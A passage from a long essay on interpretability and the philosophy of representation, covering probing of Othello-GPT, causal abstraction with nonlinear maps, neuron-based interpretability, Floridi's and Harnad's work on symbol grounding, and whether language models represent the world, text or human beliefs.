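Labelling the discs by colour suggested a complicated code, while labelling them by ownership suggested a simple one, even though the activations and the edits' success were the same in both cases. Editing a single position can't distinguish the two interpretations, because turning a black disc white on Black's turn also turns "mine" into "theirs". The difference appears only across turns. Adding the same direction to the activations each time turns black discs white on Black's turn and white discs black on White's turn, so the effect on ownership is constant but the effect on colour is not. This favours "mine or theirs" as the content, but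 it was found only because someone thought to test for ownership.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The nonlinear probe for Othello-GPT performed part of the conversion from ownership to colour. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if there is no limit on how much computation of this kind the researcher's tools may perform.

They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the first name if the order is ABBA, as it is here, and with the second if it is ABAB.

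To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a map that recodes a layer's activations into new variables, one part of which stands for the order of the names. They run the network on the sentence about Juana, replace that part with its value from an ABAB sentence, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its computation. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

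Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
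- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is clearest when the map is an enormous lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, the table can be used to identify the input and assign it whatever value the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the table can supply an activation from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to give each input a different activation and be able to produce each required output from some activation.

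Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. Their experiments suggest that people often can. They tested the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million had learned it. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, whatever their size. In the 410-million model, the most complex map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to get the task right only around step 3,000.

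In another task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to say whether the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network no longer represented the two comparisons separately there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy did not fall this way, and the most complex map scored over 80% even on the untrained network. Not quite every algorithm fit in practice, since one that copied the first input before computing the answer stayed near 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

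The same experiments also give a reason to restrict the map. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough, and linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. Training seems to put the information into a form that needs less decoding. A successful swap is therefore better evidence when the map is simple and fails on an untrained copy of the network. A map that does more computing than the later layers could do also can't show what information those layers use.

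Linear maps can mislead too. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, cite earlier studies in which a linear search for such maps produced large effects in untrained models. A search that optimizes for the effect it then measures can create that effect. Linear maps can also miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Rozner and Shain consider the method both too powerful and not powerful enough, and argue that fixing either fault makes the other worse.

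Rozner and Shain propose a test without any map. They train a model briefly on one odd example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and see where else "glam" starts to replace "duck". If the model represents duck the animal separately from duck the food, the change should spread mainly to other sentences about the animal. They also tested the suffix "-er", which does different jobs in "teacher" and "taller", and scored how well the spread of changes separated the two uses, with 0.5 as chance. Five trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.89. Untrained versions scored between 0.51 and 0.54, so the test found little structure in them. However, the test measures which examples a model learns together, and the information that shapes learning may differ from the information the model uses when it answers.

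*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises another difficulty for the idea that a direction has one fixed content. Hewitt found a single direction that made a model do four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also found two directions that each produced one behaviour but produced an unrelated third when added together. He searched for these directions deliberately, so they may be unlike the ones a network uses by itself. He replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural direction, and he accepts that some directions may still work linearly. So even if an edit along the truth direction succeeds at one strength, the same content may not explain its effect at another.

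Even a successful match under a sensible restriction does not rule out other algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that several algorithms can fit one network, and that a match is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements a particular one. They instead compare networks with each other, and built 600 that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, some by sorting the list and others by looking for duplicates. Both kinds give the same answers, but a measure based on the similarity of their activations averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates. The measure distinguishes two ways of doing a task, but it does not show what any state in either kind of network means.

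### Two meanings or one mistake

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability research. If researchers found a feature (a direction in the activations) that was active for horses and sometimes for cows at night, they would usually call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, but it could instead mean only "horse" and misrepresent the cows as horses. The same inputs activate the feature in both cases, so correlation can't distinguish them.

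John suggests looking at what training selected the feature for, although he isn't sure this is the right approach. A commenter objects, much as Fodor did, that training may never have included a cow at night, and proposes looking at what happens after a correction instead. If a friend says "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the response to cows then disappears, the earlier response was an error. This test can be used on a network that is still learning, but most networks in use have fixed weights.

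Another commenter uses predictions to judge what a state means. Someone sees a dim shape and is about to shine a torch on it. If they think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, their state may just mean "horse or cow at night". If they confidently expect a horse and the light shows a cow, they were wrong. Researchers could run the same test on a network that predicts the next frame of a video. They would also need to switch off the feature being tested and check that the network stops expecting a horse, since the expectation might come from another part of the network.

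The result may fall between the two. In the original field, when R comes on, there is a 90% chance of a horse and a 10% chance of a cow. A network that predicts exactly those odds whenever R is on is neither confident of a horse nor undecided between the animals, and its prediction isn't wrong on the evening when a cow appears. Its behaviour fits Skyrms's list of changed probabilities better than it fits either "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk".

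Harding's "correct" intervention provides a different kind of evidence about whether the activation is a mistake or has a mixed meaning. Researchers change the activation so that probes classify it as "cow". If the network's later predictions about the animal improve, the later layers had been treating the cow as a horse, which supports interpreting the original activation as a mistake. If the network was already predicting a cow correctly because other activations carried information about which animal it was, a mixed meaning is more plausible.

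The fault may also lie in the measurement. One commenter on the dialogue imagines a cat feature that responds to raccoons because of the method researchers used to find it, while the network's real cat detector ignores them. Checking the feature with a second method would help test for this. Or the real detector may also respond to raccoons, and a later layer may correct the error, so that the network as a whole is still right. Following the feature's effects through the later layers would help test for that.

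A more sceptical commenter thinks a feature has no single right meaning, so safety researchers needn't care which reading is correct as long as they know what activates the feature and what it does next. That is reasonable for inputs somebody has already tried, but the two readings lead to different expectations about new ones. A network that has mistaken a cow for a horse should change its later predictions when it gets a clearer view, whereas one with a "horse or cow" feature has made no error to correct.

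### Neurons or directions

All these tests require choosing a vehicle. Another commenter on the dialogue points out that training rewards the whole network, not its parts, so a network could recognize objects perfectly with units that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them, suitably arranged. Asking what one unit means would then be a mistake.

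For several years many researchers believed something similar about neurons, the single units inside a layer. They had found neurons in image models that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore turned to directions and to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into a larger set of features.

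In 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field, himself included, had misread its main examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. If so, the neuron tracked one property that the researchers' labels had left out, so it neither had two meanings nor tended to make mistakes.

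Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Deciding whether "the *Titanic* and voyages like it" is one content or two is a version of the disjunction problem, so the 90% estimate depends on an answer to that problem and can't be used to solve it.

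The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), deals with this partly by grouping a neuron's activations by what they do. It traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones respond to it. Most neurons have one role or one dominant role, though some are polysemantic. A short description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages where it fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

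Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, also look at what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated topics, but in both cases its effect is to make the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

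Their approach resembles that of Millikan, who based a signal's content on what its consumer does with it. The older descriptions, like Neander's theory, start from what triggers the signal. The same neuron can thus appear to have different content depending on whether one looks at its inputs or its effects. Effects alone don't determine which content is correct. The neuron's content might be "John", or the neuron might stand for a person in each case and produce the name as a result.

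Critics doubt that the new results explain much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of a large model may therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each has a clear role.

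Neurons are more useful vehicles for some purposes than for others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The best vehicle may also differ between parts of a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which all the layers share, but not in the neurons. The truth direction lies in the residual stream, so its content could remain in dispute even if every neuron that writes to it had a clear role.

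## 2005–2025: Floridi and his co-authors on symbol grounding and language models

In all of these experiments, people supplied the labels. Researchers called a square "mine" or a feature "horse" and then tested whether the label fitted. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything without people to interpret them. Floridi took up this question with Mariarosaria Taddeo in 2005 and applied it to language models in 2025.

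### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries. A person who already speaks another language might still manage it by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would move from entry to entry forever.

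Harnad thought a computer that handles symbols only by their shapes is in this second position. Its symbols have meaning for its users, as the words in a book do, but not for the computer. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on people's interpretations.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which would let it judge how alike two views are. But these copies blend into one another, so they don't mark the boundary between horses and mules. The system would therefore also learn which features reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them, and apply the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It could then define new symbols by combining grounded ones in descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".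 Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features.

### No help from the designer

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi set a strict test for proposed solutions, called the zero semantical commitment condition. It forbids building meanings into the agent beforehand or having someone who already understands the symbols supply meanings later. The agent can have sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as these don't already depend on meaning.

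Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to Harnad's proposal, using an imaginary robot called PERC. PERC has a camera and neural networks, starts with no meanings, and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If its networks learn from labelled examples, the category comes from whoever chose the examples and the labels. If they look for patterns without labels, they still need built-in biases about what to look for, and a person has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. Taddeo and Floridi also asked what would make PERC's stored view of a white horse stand for horses rather than white things. They concluded that PERC needs help to acquire the category.

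The seven other proposals they reviewed also failed. In one, an agent learned by trial and error, but its programmer had chosen the goals, rewards and punishments. Simulated evolution didn't solve this problem, because the programmer would also choose the environment and the formula for fitness.

A language model fails this test, since its developers choose both the training text and the score that training improves. Its internal states could still have content, because on Shea's theory training could give the network functions of its own. Taddeo and Floridi allow that engineers might build an agent whose symbols are somehow grounded. They ask how an agent could ground its symbols by itself, which is a more demanding question than whether an activation means "true".

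### A robot that names its own movements

Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, offered their own answer. An agent's first meanings, they proposed, are the internal states that its own actions put it in. Their example is a robot called FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory and has two parts:

- The first part moves and senses. Each kind of action or perception puts it into a particular internal state.
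- The second part has no contact with the laboratory. It reads the first part's states, but only coarsely, so that a left turn of 32° registers simply as a left turn. It attaches an unused symbol to the state and stores the pair, then uses the same symbol whenever that state comes up again.

If e is an interaction with the environment, the first part's state is f(e) and the symbol is g(f(e)).

Taddeo and Floridi argue that no one has built in a meaning beforehand, because the choice of symbol is arbitrary and the purpose of the action plays no role. They suggest that agents could learn to use symbols consistently through Hebb's rule, by which connections strengthen with use, and through evolution in an environment that favours agents following the rule. A shared vocabulary would develop later, for example because agents that hid when another agent signalled a predator would survive more often.

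Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, thinks that no system can meet the condition, including FOTOC. Using a symbol rightly or wrongly requires some standard of success, and Müller argues that such a standard requires goals. If FOTOC has goals, either someone supplied them or it had them from the start, and Taddeo and Floridi had rejected other proposals for relying on supplied or innate resources. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which is Taddeo and Floridi's own example of behaviour that needs no meaning.

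They could reply that evolution provides a standard of success without a designer, and that may work for animals. But in their scenario, the environment favours Hebb's rule because they assume it does, and they had criticised the earlier proposal for a very similar choice.

The solution also leaves no room for misrepresentation. Taddeo and Floridi say that even an action performed incorrectly supplies the meaning of its symbol. If FOTOC's second part uses one symbol for both left and right turns, they conclude that the symbol means "turning", not that the robot has mistaken a right turn for a left one. By the same reasoning, the horse detector's state R would mean "horse or cow at dusk". The distality problem also remains, because they describe the meaning as the internal state but say that the symbol names the action behind that state.

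### Levels of abstraction

Taddeo and Floridi describe FOTOC's two parts as working at different levels of abstraction. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for.

Someone describing a traffic light in Rome might use a single observable, colour, with the values red, amber and green. This ignores the light's brightness, its height and how long each colour lasts. In Oxford the description needs a fourth value, because red and amber show together for part of the cycle. An engineer building the light would want a measure of wavelength instead.

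Floridi regards a claim about a system as incomplete until its level of abstraction is clear. For example, "This light has three states" is true of the Rome light if colour is the only observable, but false if brightness is another. A height of 6 is plausible for a person in feet but not in metres.

The choice of level can also hide real order. Floridi imagines watching a chess game from a position where he can see which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook moving along a column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Seeing only the rows is just as confusing, but an observer who combines the two views can reconstruct the game.

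The labels for Othello-GPT are a similar case. Researchers applied two observables, "black or white" and "mine or theirs", to the same activations, and the second made a simple pattern visible. Under Floridi's method, researchers would state which observable they are using. The method can't determine what the network itself represents, because the person modelling the network always specifies what an observable stands for.

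### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, choose a level at which they can compare a person looking something up with a person asking a language model. Suppose Alice wants to know the main inputs for photosynthesis. She could find texts that people have written, interpret them, and arrive at propositions. Or she could prompt the model and interpret its output. The model's answer is sound if the first route would also have given her every proposition in it.

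In symbols, h is Alice's situation and W is the set of possible worlds. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, much as Carnap and Bar-Hillel matched each sentence with the states in which it holds. The two routes are

h → human texts → P_human(h)

h → prompt → trained model and prompt → output → P_AI(h)

where P_human(h) and P_AI(h) are the sets of propositions at the end of each route. The answer is sound when

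P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

Each arrow can lead to several results, since Alice could word her question in different ways, the model could produce different outputs, and an output could have more than one reading. Floridi and his co-authors therefore treat the arrows as relations, using category theory, a general mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. Ordinary set theory would be enough for this definition, but they answer that objection by arguing that category theory makes the scheme easier to extend, for instance to probabilities.

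In their example, P_human(h) contains three propositions, that light, carbon dioxide and water are inputs.

| Model's answer | Sound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Light and carbon dioxide | Yes | Both are in the human set, although water is missing |
| Light, carbon dioxide and soil | No | Soil is not in the human set |
| A refusal to answer | Yes | The empty set is a subset of every set |

Soundness measures only whether an answer goes beyond the human set, so a model that refused every question would be perfectly sound. The authors call the subset relation "entailment", but it is stricter than logical entailment. "Photosynthesis has at least one input" follows from the human set without being one of its three members, so it would count as a hallucination unless the set also included everything its members entail.

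Ambiguous prompts call for a stricter standard. If someone types "How many can I take?" and could mean either of two medicines, the model should give only propositions that are in the human sets for both, so that the answer is safe whichever medicine the person means.

### Hallucinations that are true

The scheme also includes Floridi's usual distinctions. Data are strings of tokens, and content is meaningful data, which Floridi and colleagues identify with the model's outputs. Information is true content, and knowledge is information with some explanation or justification.

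The authors count outputs as content, which is in tension with their claim that the output "Paris" is just a string of five letters until somebody interprets it. They could answer that the string already has a meaning in English, as hieroglyphs had one in Egyptian before modern scholars could read them. In that case the meaning comes from the language, not from anything inside the model.

The human set is not a list of truths, since people's texts contain mistakes. An answer can therefore be sound and false, or unsound and true:

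| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| In the human set | Sound, and information | Sound, but not information |
| Outside the human set | Hallucination, but information | Hallucination, and not information |

If every textbook contained the same error, a model that repeated it would be sound. A model that made up a birthday for a poet whose birthday no text records might get the date right by luck. That answer would be a hallucination because nothing supports it. It would still meet Floridi's definition of information, but it would not be knowledge.

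Floridi and his co-authors give the example of a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that answered a request for help with Python code. They treat the answer as correct but unsound, since Klarna's support documents don't cover Python. This puts it in the same class as a refund policy that an Air Canada chatbot invented. Whether an answer is sound depends on which texts are in the human set. If the set drew on the whole web, the Python answer would be sound, but the refund policy still wouldn't be.

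### Whether models go round the problem

The diagram includes an arrow for experience from a person's situation to the world, but the model's route has no such arrow. The people who wrote the texts connected their words to things by perceiving and acting on those things, and by answering to other people for what they said. Someone who writes "snow is white" has usually seen snow, and others can ask them to defend the claim. A model learns only the patterns in such sentences. It learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, "not that Paris is the capital of France", and the user then reads its output as a claim about Paris.

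Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use text that people have already grounded. They call this "epistemic parasitism". The idea comes from Harnad, whose *Language Writ Large* (2024) describes learning from words as parasitic on learning through sensing and acting.

A model trained only on text does depend on what people have written. But the mathematics doesn't establish the conclusion, because the authors left experience off the model's route in their diagram. The diagram also has no arrow from the world to the texts, although their argument relies on writers having put some of the world's structure into those texts. Adding that arrow creates a chain from Paris through writers and texts to the model. Dretske thought information could pass along such chains, and people who have never been to Paris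 learn about it this way.

Floridi and his co-authors extend their conclusion to models that process images and to robots. They argue that a photograph is a representation people made with a device, and that a robot processes sensor data where a person has experience. But eyes also turn light into signals for later processing, so the use of intermediate signals can't be the difference. The remaining differences are experience and participation in social norms, and the diagram doesn't explain either. The authors accept that philosophers may still disagree about whether a rich enough connection between sensing and acting could one day ground symbols.

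They also argue that hallucinations are inevitable because an ungrounded model can't check its claims against the world. Their own definition makes this doubtful. They say that restricting a system's answers to a trusted set of texts, or checking them against those texts, ensures soundness, but they don't think such a system is grounded. So an ungrounded system can be sound, and grounding doesn't ensure soundness, since people are grounded and often say things that no reliable text supports.

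### Harnad's reply

Harnad responded in December 2025 in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He agrees that language models have no grounding, but says they are cheating, not circumventing the problem. In his view, they pass a purely verbal version of Turing's test by drawing on an enormous database of crib notes. A robotic version would also require them to deal with objects as people do. He finds the arrow for experience a "pale abstraction", because grounding requires the ability to do things with the things words refer to, not just receive input from them.

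Harnad distinguishes two ways of grounding a word. In direct grounding, a learner finds out by trial, error and correction which features separate one kind of thing from another. In indirect grounding, the learner gets those features from a description in words the learner has already grounded. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a definition. Research on dictionaries suggests that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words could define all the others, which would solve the problem of learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

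This is a better explanation than a missing arrow for why reading about Paris might do more for a person than for a model. The person already has some grounded words, and in Harnad's view the model has none. Harnad also accepts the surprising consequence that the source of a definition doesn't need to be grounded, so a chatbot can teach someone the word "zebra" without being grounded itself.

The weak point of direct grounding is its reliance on correction. Taddeo and Floridi's condition rules out a teacher who already knows the categories. An animal that gets sick from eating the wrong mushroom needs no such teacher, but something must still count as going wrong for the animal, which raises Müller's point about goals again. Harnad also assumes that only sensing and acting can ground a first set of words, which is much of what is in dispute.

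Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that the symbol grounding problem applies to language models. He argues that it arises only for people who think of the mind as a computer running on an inner language of symbols, or who hold theories of meaning that he considers questionable. He instead explains meaning by the norms that people follow when they use words. Those norms leave patterns in text that models can learn, so he sees no limit in principle to how well models could perform linguistic tasks.

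Floridi and colleagues object that a model doesn't take part in these norms, because it can't commit itself to a claim or bear responsibility for one. But in slides on the same argument, Gubelmann (2024) grants that on this kind of view a model doesn't understand meaning. The two positions are therefore compatible on the main point, which is that a lack of grounding might not limit what models can do with words, even if using words well doesn't amount to understanding.

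### What the diagram leaves out

Floridi and colleagues deliberately chose a level of abstraction that ignores how a model works inside. In their diagram, a trained model is a single point in a space of possible models, with a prompt going in and an output coming out. The observables do not include activations. Two networks that always gave the same outputs would be indistinguishable, even if one computed its answers and the other looked them up in a table. At this level, one cannot describe the edits to Othello-GPT's board or draw conclusions from them.

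The user takes the last step, from output to proposition. Under this scheme, a model's outputs therefore have meaning through the people who read them. The scheme doesn't cover whether the truth direction, or any other internal state, means anything.

Floridi and his co-authors comment on language models' internal states when they answer other researchers. For instance, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think training might give some of these states the function of tracking the world. Floridi and his colleagues answer that any such tracking would derive from the grounding that people had already put into the texts. This is an objection to giving the model credit for the tracking, and it leaves open what the states are about. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the same dependence on human grounding as the only way a model could refer to anything. When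 people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in language, and training may turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

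## 2023–2026: Whether language models represent the world, text or human beliefs

A language model trained only on text learns about the world through what people write. For example, people write about Poland's capital, and their writing shapes the model's weights during training and its activations when someone types a question. By the data-processing inequality, the activations carry at least as much information about the text as about the country.

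Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, writers report it correctly 90% of the time, and an activation matches their report 95% of the time. The activation then carries 0.71 bits about the report but only 0.42 bits about the fact. This is the same distality problem that arises in vision, with sentences in the role of the light that reaches the eye.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text refers to. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the line and answers the messages itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut.

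Not everyone who disagrees with Bender and Koller thinks that a model's states are about the world. Consider a state that makes a model answer "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital. The state could be about Poland, about which words usually follow the question, or about what people believe. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, few people hear about it. A later stage, when everyone has heard but nobody has retrained the model, separates all three readings:

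| Situation | If the state is about Poland | If it is about the training text | If it is about people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Kraków is the capital, but few people know | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Everyone knows, but the model is unchanged | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

The model gives the same answer in every row, so its behaviour here can't show which reading is right.

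### Selecting states for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt Harnad's question about symbols to networks that compute with vectors. Their vector grounding problem is how these vectors could be about things in the world without depending on an outside interpreter. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for several things, such as connecting a word to a sensory image, to other words or to a database. These three connect one representation to another, so they don't explain how any representation connects to the world.

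Their answer has two conditions, which they take from function theories such as Shea's. A state must carry information about a thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

They consider the information condition easy to meet. The world leaves traces in how people write, even in word order. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others. Williams notes, however, that people often write about absent, past or fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That is true of single uses of the word, but what people write about coconuts across many texts may still correlate well with what coconuts are like.

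Selection is harder to establish because pre-training, the first and longest stage, rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns preference training, a later stage in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the preferred answers more likely. If people always choose the answer with fewer falsehoods, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. The model may still make things up, because a state can fail to perform its function.

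They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Any situation can be described in a huge number of ways, so a network with limited capacity may predict text more efficiently by tracking situations than by memorizing sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board helps it predict legal moves. They expect similar results only in limited domains.

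Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the position on the board, whereas text about Poland doesn't determine which city is its capital. The experiment shows that a network can track more than the order of its tokens. But nobody had played Othello-GPT's training games on a physical board, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's states are about physical things.

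### Why images and bodies may not help

Under these conditions, a model does not need images or a body to represent the world, and having them may not be enough. CLIP, for example, is trained only to match images with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of tracking the things in the pictures.

SayCan is a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into steps. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so attaching the robot gives the model's states no new functions. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer models that learn from images, language and movements together. Some internal states in these models persist because they help a robot act successfully, which is the kind of history the theory requires.

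In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects to the argument from preference training. He accepts that models have indirect links to the world, as people do to many things they talk about. But he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether models have meaning, when they are already impressive without that training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and a system could perform impressively without any.

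That answers the objection but raises another problem. They discuss a model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends pre-training with exactly the weights that another model has after preference training. The two models would behave identically, so no test of their current behavior could tell them apart, yet on this theory the first would lack whatever content the second gained from preference training.

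Other parts of their case can be tested, for example by comparing a model before and after preference training. If the training changed only which answers the model gave, and left the states that carry factual information almost unchanged, it would be hard to say that the training had selected those states for their accuracy.

### What human raters can reward

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the internal features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers.

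The case that a model represents human beliefs is strong when people rate its answers, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. Suppose the raters are wrong about 5 questions in 100. A model that gives the answers they believe wins every comparison, while a model that gives the true answers loses five. Accuracy helps the model only because the raters are usually right. Shea's theory favours the correlation that explains success most directly, which here is the correlation with the raters' beliefs.

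Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem by assuming that the judges can tell which answer is more truthful. Real raters could reduce it by checking answers carefully. For some tasks, developers could replace raters with a direct test, such as running the code a model writes and rewarding the model if the program works. A state that training selected this way would more plausibly represent how programs behave than anyone's opinions. Different parts of one model's training could therefore support different conclusions about what the model represents.

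Researchers could also look at questions that the raters got wrong. If a model's internal states came to match the raters' mistakes, that would count against the view that the states track the facts. If the states still matched the facts and later layers turned them into the answers raters wanted, that would count against the view that the states represent human beliefs.

Some objections would stand whatever such experiments showed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that function theories became credible by explaining organisms that evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. On this view, the theories lose that credibility when applied to models selected for adequate language, because a model gets its link to the world from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that the people who supply text and feedback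 can easily distort the truths that reach a model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people, but distinguish how a state gets its meaning from whether it has any. This is a good reply to the general objection that models borrow their meaning from people, but it doesn't answer the narrower argument that the rewards in training depended on people's beliefs rather than on the facts.

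The disagreement may matter less for what models can do. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding, without having states directed at it.

### Structure that a model exploits

A map of Poland represents the country partly because distances on the map match distances on the ground. Williams asks whether a language model's activations could represent things in a similar way, through structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the outside things they are paired with. In a rat's brain, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together.

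Researchers have found many such matches in language models. Words for similar colours produce similar activations, and activations for historical events line up roughly by date. But matches are easy to find. Williams points out that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match counts as representation only if the system exploits it. This means that later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the system must succeed because they match the outside ones.

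Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that bears on whether models respond to such relations. They found a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the other cases suggest that a relation between activations can affect the answer.

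The experiment doesn't show whether this relation corresponds to the one between countries and their capitals or just to the way their names occur together in text. To find out, Williams proposes using cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to fit the common word pairs, and see which change improves performance more.

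What counts as better performance depends on the model's training. A model that has only been pre-trained succeeds by predicting likely words, whereas preference training can also reward true answers. Even a purely predictive model might use information about real capitals. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a plausible mistake.

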